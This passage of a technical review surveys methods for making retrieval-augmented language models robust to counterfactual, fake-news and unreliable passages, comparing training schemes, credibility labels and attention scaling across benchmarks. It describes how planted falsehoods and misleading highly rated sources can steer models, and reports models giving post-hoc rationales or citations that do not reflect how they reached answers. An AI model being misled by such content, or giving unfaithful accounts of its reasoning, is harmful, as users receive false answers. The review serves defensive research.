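The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the three datasets. In the second column, each passage had a 40% chance of being replaced by a counterfactual one.

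| Training | Original passages | 40% counterfactual | All counterfactual | All on topic but unhelpful | All unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Defects detection | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Utility extraction | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| Both | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

Misleading passages hurt the untuned model more than unhelpful ones. Replacing 40% of the passages with counterfactual ones lowered its score by 11.0 points, while replacing them with unhelpful or unrelated ones lowered it by about 5.5 points. After both kinds of training, the drop was about 4 points in each case.

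The model trained on defects detection was also trained to answer questions, but only from the original passages. It did best of all when the passages were sound. When every passage was counterfactual, it answered 22.7% of questions correctly, compared with 30.3% for the model trained to answer from defective passages. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 16.4% and 21.6%. Training either model to identify false passages therefore didn't fully teach it to answer well when given them.

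Surprisingly, the fully trained model answered 33.8% of questions correctly when given only false passages, while the untuned model answered 26.5% correctly with no passages. Tu and colleagues suggest that text on the right subject helps the model recall what it knows. Practice on questions from the same datasets probably helps too. The rewritten passages may also have contained clues to the correct answers. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote them for both training and testing, and the researchers don't describe checking that the correct answer had been removed from every passage.

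They also don't compare their method with ordinary tuning on the original passages, which accounted for much of the improvement in Jin and colleagues' experiments. They don't measure how often the trained model's verdicts are right, either.

### A written rationale

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its own training rationales, which give reasons as well as a verdict. They gave the model a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful passages and explain how they led to the answer. If none of the passages fitted, the model was to explain the answer from its own knowledge. They then used ordinary instruction tuning to train the same model to produce these rationales, including the answer, from the question and passages alone.

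The researchers checked the rationales by searching each one for the correct answer. It appeared in 98% of the rationales for questions with at least one relevant passage, and in 89% of all rationales. A rationale that named the right answer for a bad reason would still pass this check.

The table shows how often the output contained the correct answer. For the last dataset, whose questions have several correct answers, it shows a similar measure.

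| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, no training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Tuned on answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| Tuned on rationales | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

This measure favours long outputs, because a paragraph is more likely than a short answer to mention the right name. When GPT-4o judged the Natural Questions answers instead, the advantage of rationales over answers fell from 9.1 points to 4.6, which is still a useful improvement.

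The rationales appear to help partly by giving the model practice in writing explanations, even ones that ignore the evidence, and describing the passages accurately may not be their main benefit. In one variation, the model wrote the training rationales without seeing any passages. The tuned model then scored 64.5% on PopQA, which kept about two-thirds of the gain over tuning on answers. On ASQA, it kept a little over a third.

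Wei and colleagues used ordinary search results with no planted falsehoods, so they mostly trained their model to ignore irrelevant text. Tu and colleagues tested InstructRAG on counterfactual passages, using Llama-3.2-3B. With 40% counterfactual passages, it scored 27.7%, below the untuned model's 32.8%. With all passages counterfactual, it scored 9.6% and the untuned model scored 9.0%. They don't specify whether they used the fine-tuned version or the one that only shows the model sample rationales, so these results are weak evidence against the training.

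Later work gave the rationale a fixed structure. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a trace in three steps. The model first marks each document as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, notes a key fact and rates the source. It then names the type of conflict, using the five classes from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, and finally writes an answer with citations or refuses. Training on only 862 examples made the models much better at refusing when the evidence was insufficient. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the untuned models scored at most 0.429 and the tuned ones at least 0.826. Under a 40-word prompt, models tuned to give only the answer did worse on every measure than those tuned on traces.

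However, this result provides little evidence about planted falsehoods. Only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples contained misinformation, and a model can't mark an individual document as false. The factual grounding metric counts claims that a suitable document supports and the answer cites, so it measures faithfulness to the evidence more than truth.

### TRACE: debates as training material

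Writing a rationale makes each answer longer. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used debate only to create the training data. In their method, TRACE, the model being trained first answers a question without any passages. It then answers with the passages and revises its answer over up to five rounds of debate, in which a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, criticises the answers and DeepSeek-R1-8B decides when to stop.

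TRACE trains on records built from the answers in each round of the debate, not on the transcript. It compares these answers with the known correct one and keeps at most two representative wrong answers. Suppose a passage places George Eliot's death in Atlanta, and the model says London at first but Atlanta after two rounds. The training record would contain the question and passage as input, London as the correct answer, and Atlanta as the answer to suppress. It would also have the label "internal", because the model's stored knowledge was right and the passage was wrong. The other labels are "external", for the reverse, and "both". TRACE discards a question if neither source supports the correct answer.

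The loss has four terms. In the formulas below, $x$ is the question and passages, $y^+$ is the correct output and $y^-$ is a wrong one. The sets $A^+$ and $A^-$ contain the $n^+$ and $n^-$ token positions inside the answers, excluding the surrounding tags. Each formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors.

The first term, $L_{CE}$, is the usual instruction-tuning loss on the correct output, averaged over its tokens. The second penalises the model for giving the wrong answer a high probability:

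$$L_{UL} = -\frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{t \in A^-} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-)\big)$$

If "Atlanta" were one token, this penalty would be about 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. The penalty also applies to tokens that the two answers share. If the correct answer is "John Clarke" and the wrong one is "John Clauser", $L_{CE}$ raises the probability of "John" while $L_{UL}$ lowers it.

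The other two terms deal with a side effect of the training. Some models began the right answer but stopped too early, writing "First" for "First Lady of the United States". The third term therefore gives more weight to tokens near the end of an answer:

$$L_{ans} = -\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{t \in A^+} (1+\rho a_t)\log p_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+)$$

Here $a_t$ rises from 0 at the start of the answer towards 1 at its end, and $\rho$ sets how much extra weight the last tokens get. The fourth term penalises $p_t^{end}$, the total probability of tokens that would end the output before the answer is complete:

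$$L_{end} = -\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{t \in A^+} \log(1-p_t^{end})$$

The total is

$$L_{total} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\big(L_{CE} + \lambda_{neg}L_{UL}\big) + \lambda_{comp}\big(L_{ans}+\lambda_{end}L_{end}\big)$$

where each $\lambda$ sets the strength of a term and $L_{UL}$ applies only to records with a wrong answer. The weight $\omega_i$ depends partly on the source label. The labels thus determine how much each of the $N$ records counts, but the model never learns to state them.

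The next table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three kinds of question from ConFiQA. One kind needs a single fact, and the other two need several. Knowledgeable-R1 is a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passages | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passages | Llama3.1-8B, correct passages | Llama3.1-8B, wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 28.02 | 28.02 | 31.83 | 32.46 |
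| Passages, no training | 68.81 | 10.95 | 67.75 | 21.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.78 | 22.65 | 75.31 | 37.99 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.16 | 36.89 | 78.01 | 47.03 |
| TRACE | 89.63 | 41.39 | 89.32 | 46.17 |

TRACE made both models better at using sound evidence and at resisting false evidence. Simply distrusting the passages could not have improved both. On Llama, TRACE did no better than Knowledgeable-R1 when the passages were wrong. The wrong passages sometimes contained useful evidence, because for one kind of question only one step in a longer chain was false.

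Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the Qwen model.

| Version | Correct passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 89.63 | 41.39 |
| No debate | 86.23 | 39.26 |
| The trained model's original version plays every role | 88.35 | 39.82 |
| No penalties for incomplete answers | 84.95 | 37.79 |

The two penalties for incomplete answers mattered more than the debate, even with wrong passages, where the debate added about 2 points. Part of TRACE's gain therefore comes from finishing answers properly, which exact matching rewards, and not from choosing the right source. Without the debate, the method still trained on the model's answers with and without passages, and it scored far above ordinary fine-tuning. No experiment removed only $L_{UL}$, so the value of penalising wrong answers is unknown.

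TRACE did especially well when passages contradicted each other, getting 90.58% correct with Qwen and 92.58% with Llama. It was weaker when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones. On HotpotQA, it scored below ordinary fine-tuning with both models.

### What a user can inspect

These methods give a user very different amounts to check.

| Method | Output in normal use | Further information |
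|---|---|---|
| Hong's discriminator | Answer | A developer can read the probability for each passage |
| RbFT | Answer | The model can give verdicts if asked separately |
| InstructRAG | Rationale and answer | The rationale names the useful passages |
| Mishra's traces | Verdicts, conflict type and cited answer | A program can check each part of the trace |
| TRACE | Answer | Source labels exist only in the training data |

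Training the model to output only an answer gives the fastest responses. RbFT took 0.196 seconds per question on Llama, about the same as the untuned model's 0.193. But a user who wants the model's verdicts on the passages has to make a second request, and those verdicts may not match the judgement behind the first answer.

The Nobel example shows what each form can express. Hong's discriminator might give the passage on the 2022 prize a high probability of alteration. A developer would then know the passage was suspect but not why. None of RbFT's four verdicts fits the passage well, because it contains no error yet supports the wrong answer. Mishra's traces could classify the conflict as outdated information. A free-text rationale could add that Aspect won in 2022 and that another passage reports a later prize, and a user could check both dates. But free text is harder for a program to score,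 and a convincing explanation may still be wrong.

### Whether the verdict governs the answer

A visible verdict explains the model's answer only if the model relies on it to reach that answer. A model could call the Atlanta passage false and then answer Atlanta anyway. It could also choose London first and then produce a verdict to match.

Hong's experiment with GPT-3.5 comes close to a direct test, because it changes the classifications in the prompt. On the Natural Questions part of MacNoise, GPT-3.5 averaged 29.7% with passages only, 33.3% after classifying them itself, and 35.0% with the discriminator's classifications. GPT-3.5's own classifications were almost random, so most of the first gain probably came from the warning that some passages might be false. Replacing its classifications with the discriminator's, which were far more accurate, added only 1.7 points. The same change added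 4.8 points on TriviaQA, which suggests that the classifications have some influence. Even accurate classifications could not have restored full accuracy, because the altered passages had replaced truthful ones.

Newer models can also detect conflicts without resolving them. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a document that contradicted the model's stored answer, but only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Those responses were much more likely to keep the stored answer. This doesn't prove that detecting the conflict caused the model to keep its answer, since rejecting a document may itself make a model more likely to mention the disagreement. Some responses, particularly from Gemini and Qwen models, pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's answer.

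*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in seven models. Their internal activations showed signs that they had detected disagreement between passages, yet the models often failed to resolve it. They tended to favour evidence that came earlier in the input, so position can override a detected conflict.

The same doubt applies to citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examined a Cohere system that predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite before it writes its answer. The researchers took statements that the model had cited, added them to other documents, including random ones, and checked whether the model would cite those documents instead. They report evidence of post-rationalisation, in which a model fits its citations to an answer it reached another way.

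Mishra's comparison is more encouraging, because models that learned to write verdicts gave better answers than models tuned on answers alone. But trace training also gives a model more practice in reading documents, which could improve its answers even if it ignored its own verdicts. A stricter test would reverse one of the model's verdicts and have the model continue from the edited text, with the documents unchanged. If the model had marked the Atlanta passage as false and still answered London after the reversal, the verdict probably didn't cause that answer.

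## Training a model to use reliability labels from outside

A model can use someone else's rating of a passage's reliability instead of judging the passage itself. The rating can go into the input next to the passage, and training can teach the model to rely more on highly rated text. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this Credibility-aware Generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They trained models to do it because they found that models without this training, including ChatGPT, made little use of such labels.

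### How the training examples got their labels

The training questions came from seven datasets of general questions, reading comprehension and dialogue. Pan and colleagues divided the retrieved documents into passages and single sentences. A search program scored how well each text matched the question, and they sorted the scores into high, medium and low. They then put each text into the model's input after a phrase such as "Low credibility of text".

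The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but its breakdown by dataset adds up to 27,440. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accounts for 12,552. The other six datasets total 14,888, so the 15,000 figure may leave out PubMedQA.

The researchers chose three reliability levels over exact scores because the levels are simpler and less sensitive to small errors. When they gave four untrained models labels from 0 to 9 instead, 12 of the 16 results got worse.

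The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled texts and correct answer, and had it explain the answer using the texts and their labels. GPT-3.5 therefore didn't have to decide which text to trust. In the Nobel example, it might have written that a high-credibility passage reports Agostini's prize while the passage on Aspect has a low label. This explanation replaced the short answer as the desired response. Finally, the researchers trained LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B with ordinary instruction tuning, including the labels in the input.

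### The labelling rule in the tests

For general questions, the tests used relevance labels like those in training. For questions about the news, the researchers also took account of a text's age and source:

$$c = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/h \rfloor,\; 1),\; S\big)$$

$R$ is relevance and $S$ is the reliability of the source, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). $T$ is the text's age when someone asks the question, and $h$ is how long news on that question stays current. The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. A language model chose $h$ from five options between one week and six months, by majority vote over three attempts.

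Suppose someone asks who won the latest Nobel Prize in Physics a week after the 2023 announcement, and $h$ is six months. The ratings below are invented.

| Text | $R$ | Age | $R$ after lowering for age | $S$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the 2023 prize | 3 | One week | 3 | 3 | High |
| Announcement of the 2022 prize | 3 | Just over a year | 1 | 3 | Low |
| Article on the academy | 2 | One month | 2 | 3 | Medium |
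| Fake report that Benjamin List won | 3 | One day | 3 | 1 | Low |

The rule separates Agostini from Aspect, which a rating of the publisher alone could not do. But an outdated text, an irrelevant one and an invented one can all get the same low label, so the model doesn't learn what is wrong with a text. The rule is also suited only to news, because $h$ is never longer than six months and so any text over a year old gets the lowest label, even a sound biography that says where George Eliot died.

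### The fake-news test

Pan and colleagues took 480 multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes published from July 2023 onwards. Each question came with a genuine news item, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote fake articles and tweets supporting a wrong option. The researchers gave every fake a low source rating, so the rule always labelled it low. The table shows the share of correct answers when three-quarters of the items were fake.

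| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.408 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.315 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.430 | 0.279 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, tuned without labels | 0.329 | 0.383 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, tuned with labels | – | 0.442 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, tuned with labels | – | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned with labels | – | 0.613 |

Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so without labels most of the untrained models did worse than chance. The fakes evidently led them to the wrong option.

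LLaMA-2-70B appears to have done worse with labels, but its score of 0.430 without them may be a misprint. The paper's appendix gives 0.192 for the same test, and 0.277 when only half the items were fake. A model is unlikely to do better as the share of fakes rises. If 0.192 is right, the labels helped this model too.

Tuning with labels clearly helped Mistral. The evidence for LLaMA-2-7B is weaker, because a copy tuned on the same questions without labels did nearly as well. When two-thirds of the items were fake, this copy scored 0.477 with labels in its input, compared with 0.465 for the model tuned with labels. ChatGPT reached 0.450 without tuning when prompted to analyse the labels and the content together.

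Tuning with labels had a larger advantage on questions about recent events with outdated documents, where LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.826 after tuning with labels and 0.589 after tuning without them. The second model had also trained on short answers instead of explanations, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The measure counted any output that contained the correct answer as correct, which favours a model that writes more.

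The fake-news test also has faults. One sample question asks which Republican had just left the 2024 presidential race, and the answer is Mike Pence. Three texts with low reliability labels concern Nikki Haley, but one reports that she is staying in the race. The prompt asked for an example of news the researchers wanted "to avoid", which the program may have misinterpreted.

ChatGPT scored only 0.291 when every low-labelled text was discarded, which was worse than when it had all the texts and their labels. This result is also hard to explain, because discarding those texts should have removed all the fakes. The rule may have given some genuine articles a low label too, for relevance or age, and some models may have answered in a form that the scoring missed.

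The labels already identify the fakes, so none of these scores measures whether a model can recognise one. Labels in the training set reflected only a text's relevance to the question, not any rating of its source. The models learned to favour text marked "high credibility", and they kept doing so when the mark meant something else. Pan and colleagues also labelled texts by how well they matched a user's profile and had a tuned model recommend travel destinations. The model followed those labels too, though they had nothing to do with truth.

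### CrAM: scaling attention instead of training

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, apply reliability scores without fine-tuning. They change the model's attention, its internal weights on earlier tokens. For a passage with score $s_i$, they compute

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the passages. They multiply the attention on each of the passage's tokens by $\bar{s}_i$, leave the question's tokens alone, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

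Suppose the attention is 0.4 on the question, 0.3 on a passage scored 10 and 0.3 on a passage scored 1. The second passage's weight becomes 0, and rescaling gives the question 0.57 and the first passage 0.43. Scores of 10 and 9 would give the same result, because the lowest-scored passage always gets 0. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so that case needs another rule.

A model computes attention weights in many parallel units called heads, and CrAM changes the weights in only some of them. Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with a false passage, and measured how much changing each head reduced the probability of the wrong answer. They ranked the heads by this effect and used another 100 questions to decide how many to change. Changing every head, rather than a selection, cut Llama3-8B's score on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

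In the main tests, each question came with four retrieved Wikipedia passages and one false passage written by GPT-3.5. Ideal scores were 10 for the Wikipedia passages and 1 for the false one. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score the passages. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Model | No scores | Ideal scores in the prompt | CrAM, ideal scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | Low-scored passages removed, GPT-3.5's scores |
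|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.5 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 11.9 | 12.5 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.0 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

CrAM's performance dropped by 6.0 to 8.5 points here, and by 0.8 to 3.7 points on TriviaQA, when GPT-3.5's scores replaced the ideal ones. It still performed much better than using no scores, and slightly better than removing the low-scored passages.

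With ideal scores, Llama3-8B did better using CrAM than the 33.1% it reached with the four Wikipedia passages alone. Deng and colleagues think this is because some false passages mention the correct answer while denying it, as in a claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A test with subtler falsehoods might therefore show a smaller benefit.

CrAM on Llama2-13B also beat Pan and colleagues' tuned 13B model when the input contained one to three false passages. That comparison used ideal scores and a measure that penalises extra words, which disadvantages a model trained to write explanations. CrAM also needs access to the attention weights, so it can't run on a commercial model that returns only text.

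### Ideal labels and estimated ones

Pan and colleagues measured how much imperfect relevance labels lower their method's scores. They compared labels from the search program with perfect labels, which marked the supporting evidence high and everything else low. On average over three datasets, perfect labels raised the tuned 7B model's score by 14.4 points and the 13B model's by 10.3. Most of the difference came from MuSiQue, where the 7B model's score rose from 0.340 to 0.626. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, so a low label on one useful passage can keep the model from reaching the answer.

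In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods perform when a language model estimates the reliability scores. Their own method needs no fine-tuning. It breaks documents into short statements of fact, and the language model GLM-4-Flash rates each one from 0 to 10. The system combines this rating with a measure of relevance, giving the rating 60% of the weight, and links the best statements into chains of evidence. The answering model receives either the statements or the full documents they came from.

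They added one false document per question. In the ideal setting, Wikipedia documents were given a score of 10 and false ones a score of 1. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama3-8B.

| Method | HotpotQA, ideal | HotpotQA, estimated | MuSiQue, ideal | MuSiQue, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 | 20.1 | 15.3 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
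| ReliableRAG, statements | 53.4 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, full documents | 55.1 | 32.3 | 30.9 | 17.6 |

On HotpotQA, the full-document version performed best of the four with ideal scores and worst with estimated ones, a drop of 22.8 points. This may be because a false document can end up in the input in full if the evaluator rates just one of its statements highly. The version that put scores in the prompt dropped only 9.9 points, perhaps because the model could still base its answer on the text as well as the scores. Results with ideal scores are therefore a poor guide to which method to use in practice.

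Estimated scores were still much better than none. With the false document and no scores, Llama3-8B answered 19.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. With ideal scores in the prompt, it answered 48.4% correctly, close to the 49.9% it achieved without the false document. This model therefore used labels well without any training, which weakens Pan and colleagues' original reason for fine-tuning.

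Jiang and colleagues also tested Pan's tuned 7B model, which answered only 5.8% of HotpotQA questions exactly right with ideal scores. They attribute this to its long explanations, so the figure is a poor measure of how well it used the labels. On a measure that gives credit for partial overlap, it got 21.5% with ideal scores and 17.9% with estimated ones.

They measured the evaluator's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sound item scores higher than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The evaluator reached 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single statements. The lower figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because a false document can contain true statements, and a high score for one of those would count as an error.

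The evaluator is prompted to judge from its own knowledge, so its labels are not independent evidence as a fact-checker's would be, and it has little basis for judging obscure or recent facts. Its task here may have been easier than usual because the sound documents came from Wikipedia, which language models are commonly trained on.

### Ratings of publishers

Publisher ratings don't depend on a model recognising the facts. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* using CONFACT, a set of 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing web pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this as true, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial.

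The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers assess news outlets. For outlets the site didn't cover, a language model searched the web and wrote a description. Ge and colleagues tried three ways of using this information with models that hadn't been trained to use it: removing pages that came from poorly rated sources, adding a credibility score to the ranking of passages, and placing a description of the source beside each passage.

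About 80% of the claims are false, so a model that always answered "no" would be correct about 80% of the time. The table therefore uses macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" equally and would give that model about 44. "Extended" means the site's ratings plus the generated descriptions.

| Use of source information | LLaMA-3.1, site ratings | LLaMA-3.1, extended | Mistral, site ratings | Mistral, extended |
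|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.13 | 66.13 | 70.82 | 70.82 |
| Poorly rated sources removed | 66.28 | 62.30 | 70.98 | 68.62 |
| Score added to ranking | 62.75 | 65.00 | 67.82 | 70.02 |
| Description beside the passage | 67.96 | 69.30 | 73.06 | 73.46 |

Putting descriptions beside the passages raised scores by only about 2 to 3 points. The paper's text reports a 10-point gain for LLaMA-3.1, but its results table doesn't support that. Adding credibility to the ranking lowered every score in the table, because a trusted outlet may publish nothing useful on the claim. Removing sources raised scores only slightly when it relied on the site's own ratings, and lowered them by 2 to 4 points when a language model extended those ratings.

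A publisher's record is also a weak guide to whether a single article is reliable. Media Bias/Fact Check flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. Human annotators did no better, rating 69.8% of those flagged sources as trustworthy.

A service can avoid rating the whole web by searching only a chosen collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off between a curated collection, which the service can trust but which can't answer every question, and the open web, which covers almost everything but varies in quality. Tests that assume good labels don't address the difficulty of rating sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, adds a reliability score to the search ranking but evaluates it only where information about the source type identifies the unreliable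 documents.

### What a wrong label does

A model that always follows its reliability labels can't be more accurate than the labels. Suppose each question comes with one truthful and one misleading passage, and the model always uses the one with the higher score. With an evaluator as good as ReliableRAG's was on whole documents, the model would choose correctly about 86% of the time. With scores as poor as those for single statements, it would choose correctly about 67% of the time. If the model could pick the truthful passage 80% of the time from the text alone, always following the scores would raise its accuracy by 6 points in the first case and lower it by 13 in the second.

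A model would do better to treat the label as one more piece of evidence than to follow it every time. A label that is right 86% of the time gives odds of about 6 to 1. Suppose the model's other evidence favours the truthful passage by 10 to 1, and the label wrongly favours the misleading one. If the two are independent, the combined odds still favour the truth by about 1.6 to 1, but a model that always followed the label would give the wrong answer. Independence is doubtful when a language model produces the label, because it may have learned the same mistakes as the model that answers.

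How a system uses labels also determines whether it can recover from a wrong one. A model can't use a passage that has been removed, and CrAM removes the lowest-scored passage entirely from the selected heads. Pan and colleagues' models still see all the text. Because their training labels were imperfect, some examples probably had the answer in a text with a low label, which may have taught the models not to dismiss such texts completely. Pan and colleagues didn't test this by reversing the labels, and their comparison with perfect labels covered relevance, not false passages marked as reliable.

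Instruction tuning can teach a model how far to trust reliability labels only if the training labels are wrong about as often as the labels it will see in use. If a high label nearly always marks the right answer in training, the model can learn to answer correctly without checking the text. Someone who gets a false article onto a highly rated site could then mislead that model more easily than one that had never seen a label.

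## Training the choice between stored knowledge and retrieved evidence

When a passage says George Eliot died in Atlanta but the model's stored answer is London, TRACE trains the model to answer London, whereas other researchers would reward it for answering Atlanta.

Both groups use ConFiQA, a test that includes passages supporting wrong answers. On those passages, TRACE's developers counted the true answer as correct, while Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, counted the passage's answer as correct. A model that improves under one scoring rule therefore tends to do worse under the other.

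### Rewarding a model for following the passage

Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 question-passage pairs from Wikidata facts. For the counterfactual examples, one of four kinds, they replaced part of each fact with something similar but false before GPT-4o wrote the passage, and they made the false version the target answer. A model can't get the reward for that answer from memory, so it has to read the passage.

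The model writes its reasoning, an answer in full sentences and a short answer. One reward checks the short answer and another checks the format. For the third, the full-sentence answer replaces the passage in a new input, and the model earns the reward if it can still produce the target from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the short answers instead led the model to copy fragments of the passage rather than write sentences. GPT-4o rated the quality of that model's longer texts at 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

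CANOE raised the rate at which LLaMA-3-8B gave the passage's answer on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 80.9%. On four sets of ordinary questions with real search results, it raised the share of outputs containing the correct answer from 44.8% to 51.7%, so the training did more than make the model accept falsehoods. It is unclear how much the counterfactual examples contributed to this gain. Replacing them with factual ones lowered the average score on short answers, but that average includes tests where following a false passage counts as correct.

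Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, pursued the same goal by training a model to quote. They had noticed that, among six models, those that copied more of their wording from the context made fewer unsupported claims. They measure copying by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

where $|A|$ is the length of the answer and $|f|$ the length of each copied fragment. If 8 of an answer's 10 words are copied, $\kappa$ is 0.8 in every case, but $\delta$ is 6.4 for one fragment of eight words and only 1.6 for four fragments of two.

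The researchers generated six answers to each question, three of them by prompting for heavy copying. They filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and had a language model rank the rest. They then trained their model, CopyPasteLLM, on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, using only 365 questions with about five pairs each.

On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with counterfactual passages, the Llama-3-8B version of CopyPasteLLM chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CANOE. But 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Although the researchers removed those questions from the test, the model had still been trained on the same kind of question. ConFiQA is a fairer comparison, and CopyPasteLLM still led there by 83.6% to 64.3% on questions that needed a single fact.

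This training is well justified when the document is the authority. A company's price list or a law passed last week may contradict what a model has stored, and the user wants to know what the document contains. A counterfactual passage imitates that situation, because the model has stored a different answer and only the passage supports the target. Long and colleagues are concerned with rare diseases, where even a doctor may not know enough to notice that an answer departs from its source.

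One objection to rewarding a model for following its passage is that newer and false documents look alike in training, because both contradict the stored answer and following either earns the same reward. Si and colleagues found that CANOE answered FaithEval's questions about as well as the untuned model when neither had a passage. Its stored knowledge had therefore survived, but this doesn't show that the model would use it to reject a false passage. They also report that GPT-4o scored 96.3% on these questions without passages and 47.5% with counterfactual ones. They treat the second figure as a weakness, but a model that recognised and rejected the falsehoods would score just as badly.

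A model can't learn a consistent rule from a training set that gives opposite target answers to identically worded questions. Specifying in each question whether it asks for the document's answer or the true one would remove part of this conflict.

### What imitation leaves out

Instruction tuning trains a model only on good answers, so it doesn't identify which wrong answer to avoid. Suppose the correct answer is London, and the model gives London a probability of 0.5, Atlanta 0.3 and all other places 0.2. If training raises London to 0.7, the loss is the same whether Atlanta keeps all of the remaining 0.3 or none of it. Goyal and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning can also change how much a model relies on context.

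Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a pair of answers to the same input. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid q,d)}{p_{ref}(y^+ \mid q,d)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid q,d)}{p_{ref}(y^- \mid q,d)}\right]\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is the set of passages, $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $p_{ref}$ is the probability under a frozen copy made before this stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference counts.

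At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. With $\tau$ at 1, doubling the probability of London and halving that of Atlanta lowers the loss to 0.22. Leaving London's probability unchanged and cutting Atlanta's to a quarter of its starting value gives the same loss. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that DPO mainly makes rejected answers less likely, and therefore adds the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the preferred answer.

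DPO also handles shared wording well, because if both answers begin with "She died in", those words contribute equally to the two halves of the bracket and cancel out. They do not cancel in TRACE's penalty on wrong answers.

### KnowPO: two opposite errors

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *KnowPO* to correct two errors. One, which they call contextual ignorance, is answering from memory when a passage contains a different answer. The other, contextual overinclusion, is taking an answer from text that doesn't support it. Training against only one tends to make the other worse.

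Their own example asks who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. The model's stored answer is Joe Biden.

| Context | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden has withdrawn, Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly is a possible running mate | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden | Ignoring the context |
| The same | Kamala Harris | Mark Kelly | Taking in too much |
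| Lyndon Johnson withdrew in 1968, and Hubert Humphrey became the nominee | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey | Taking in too much |

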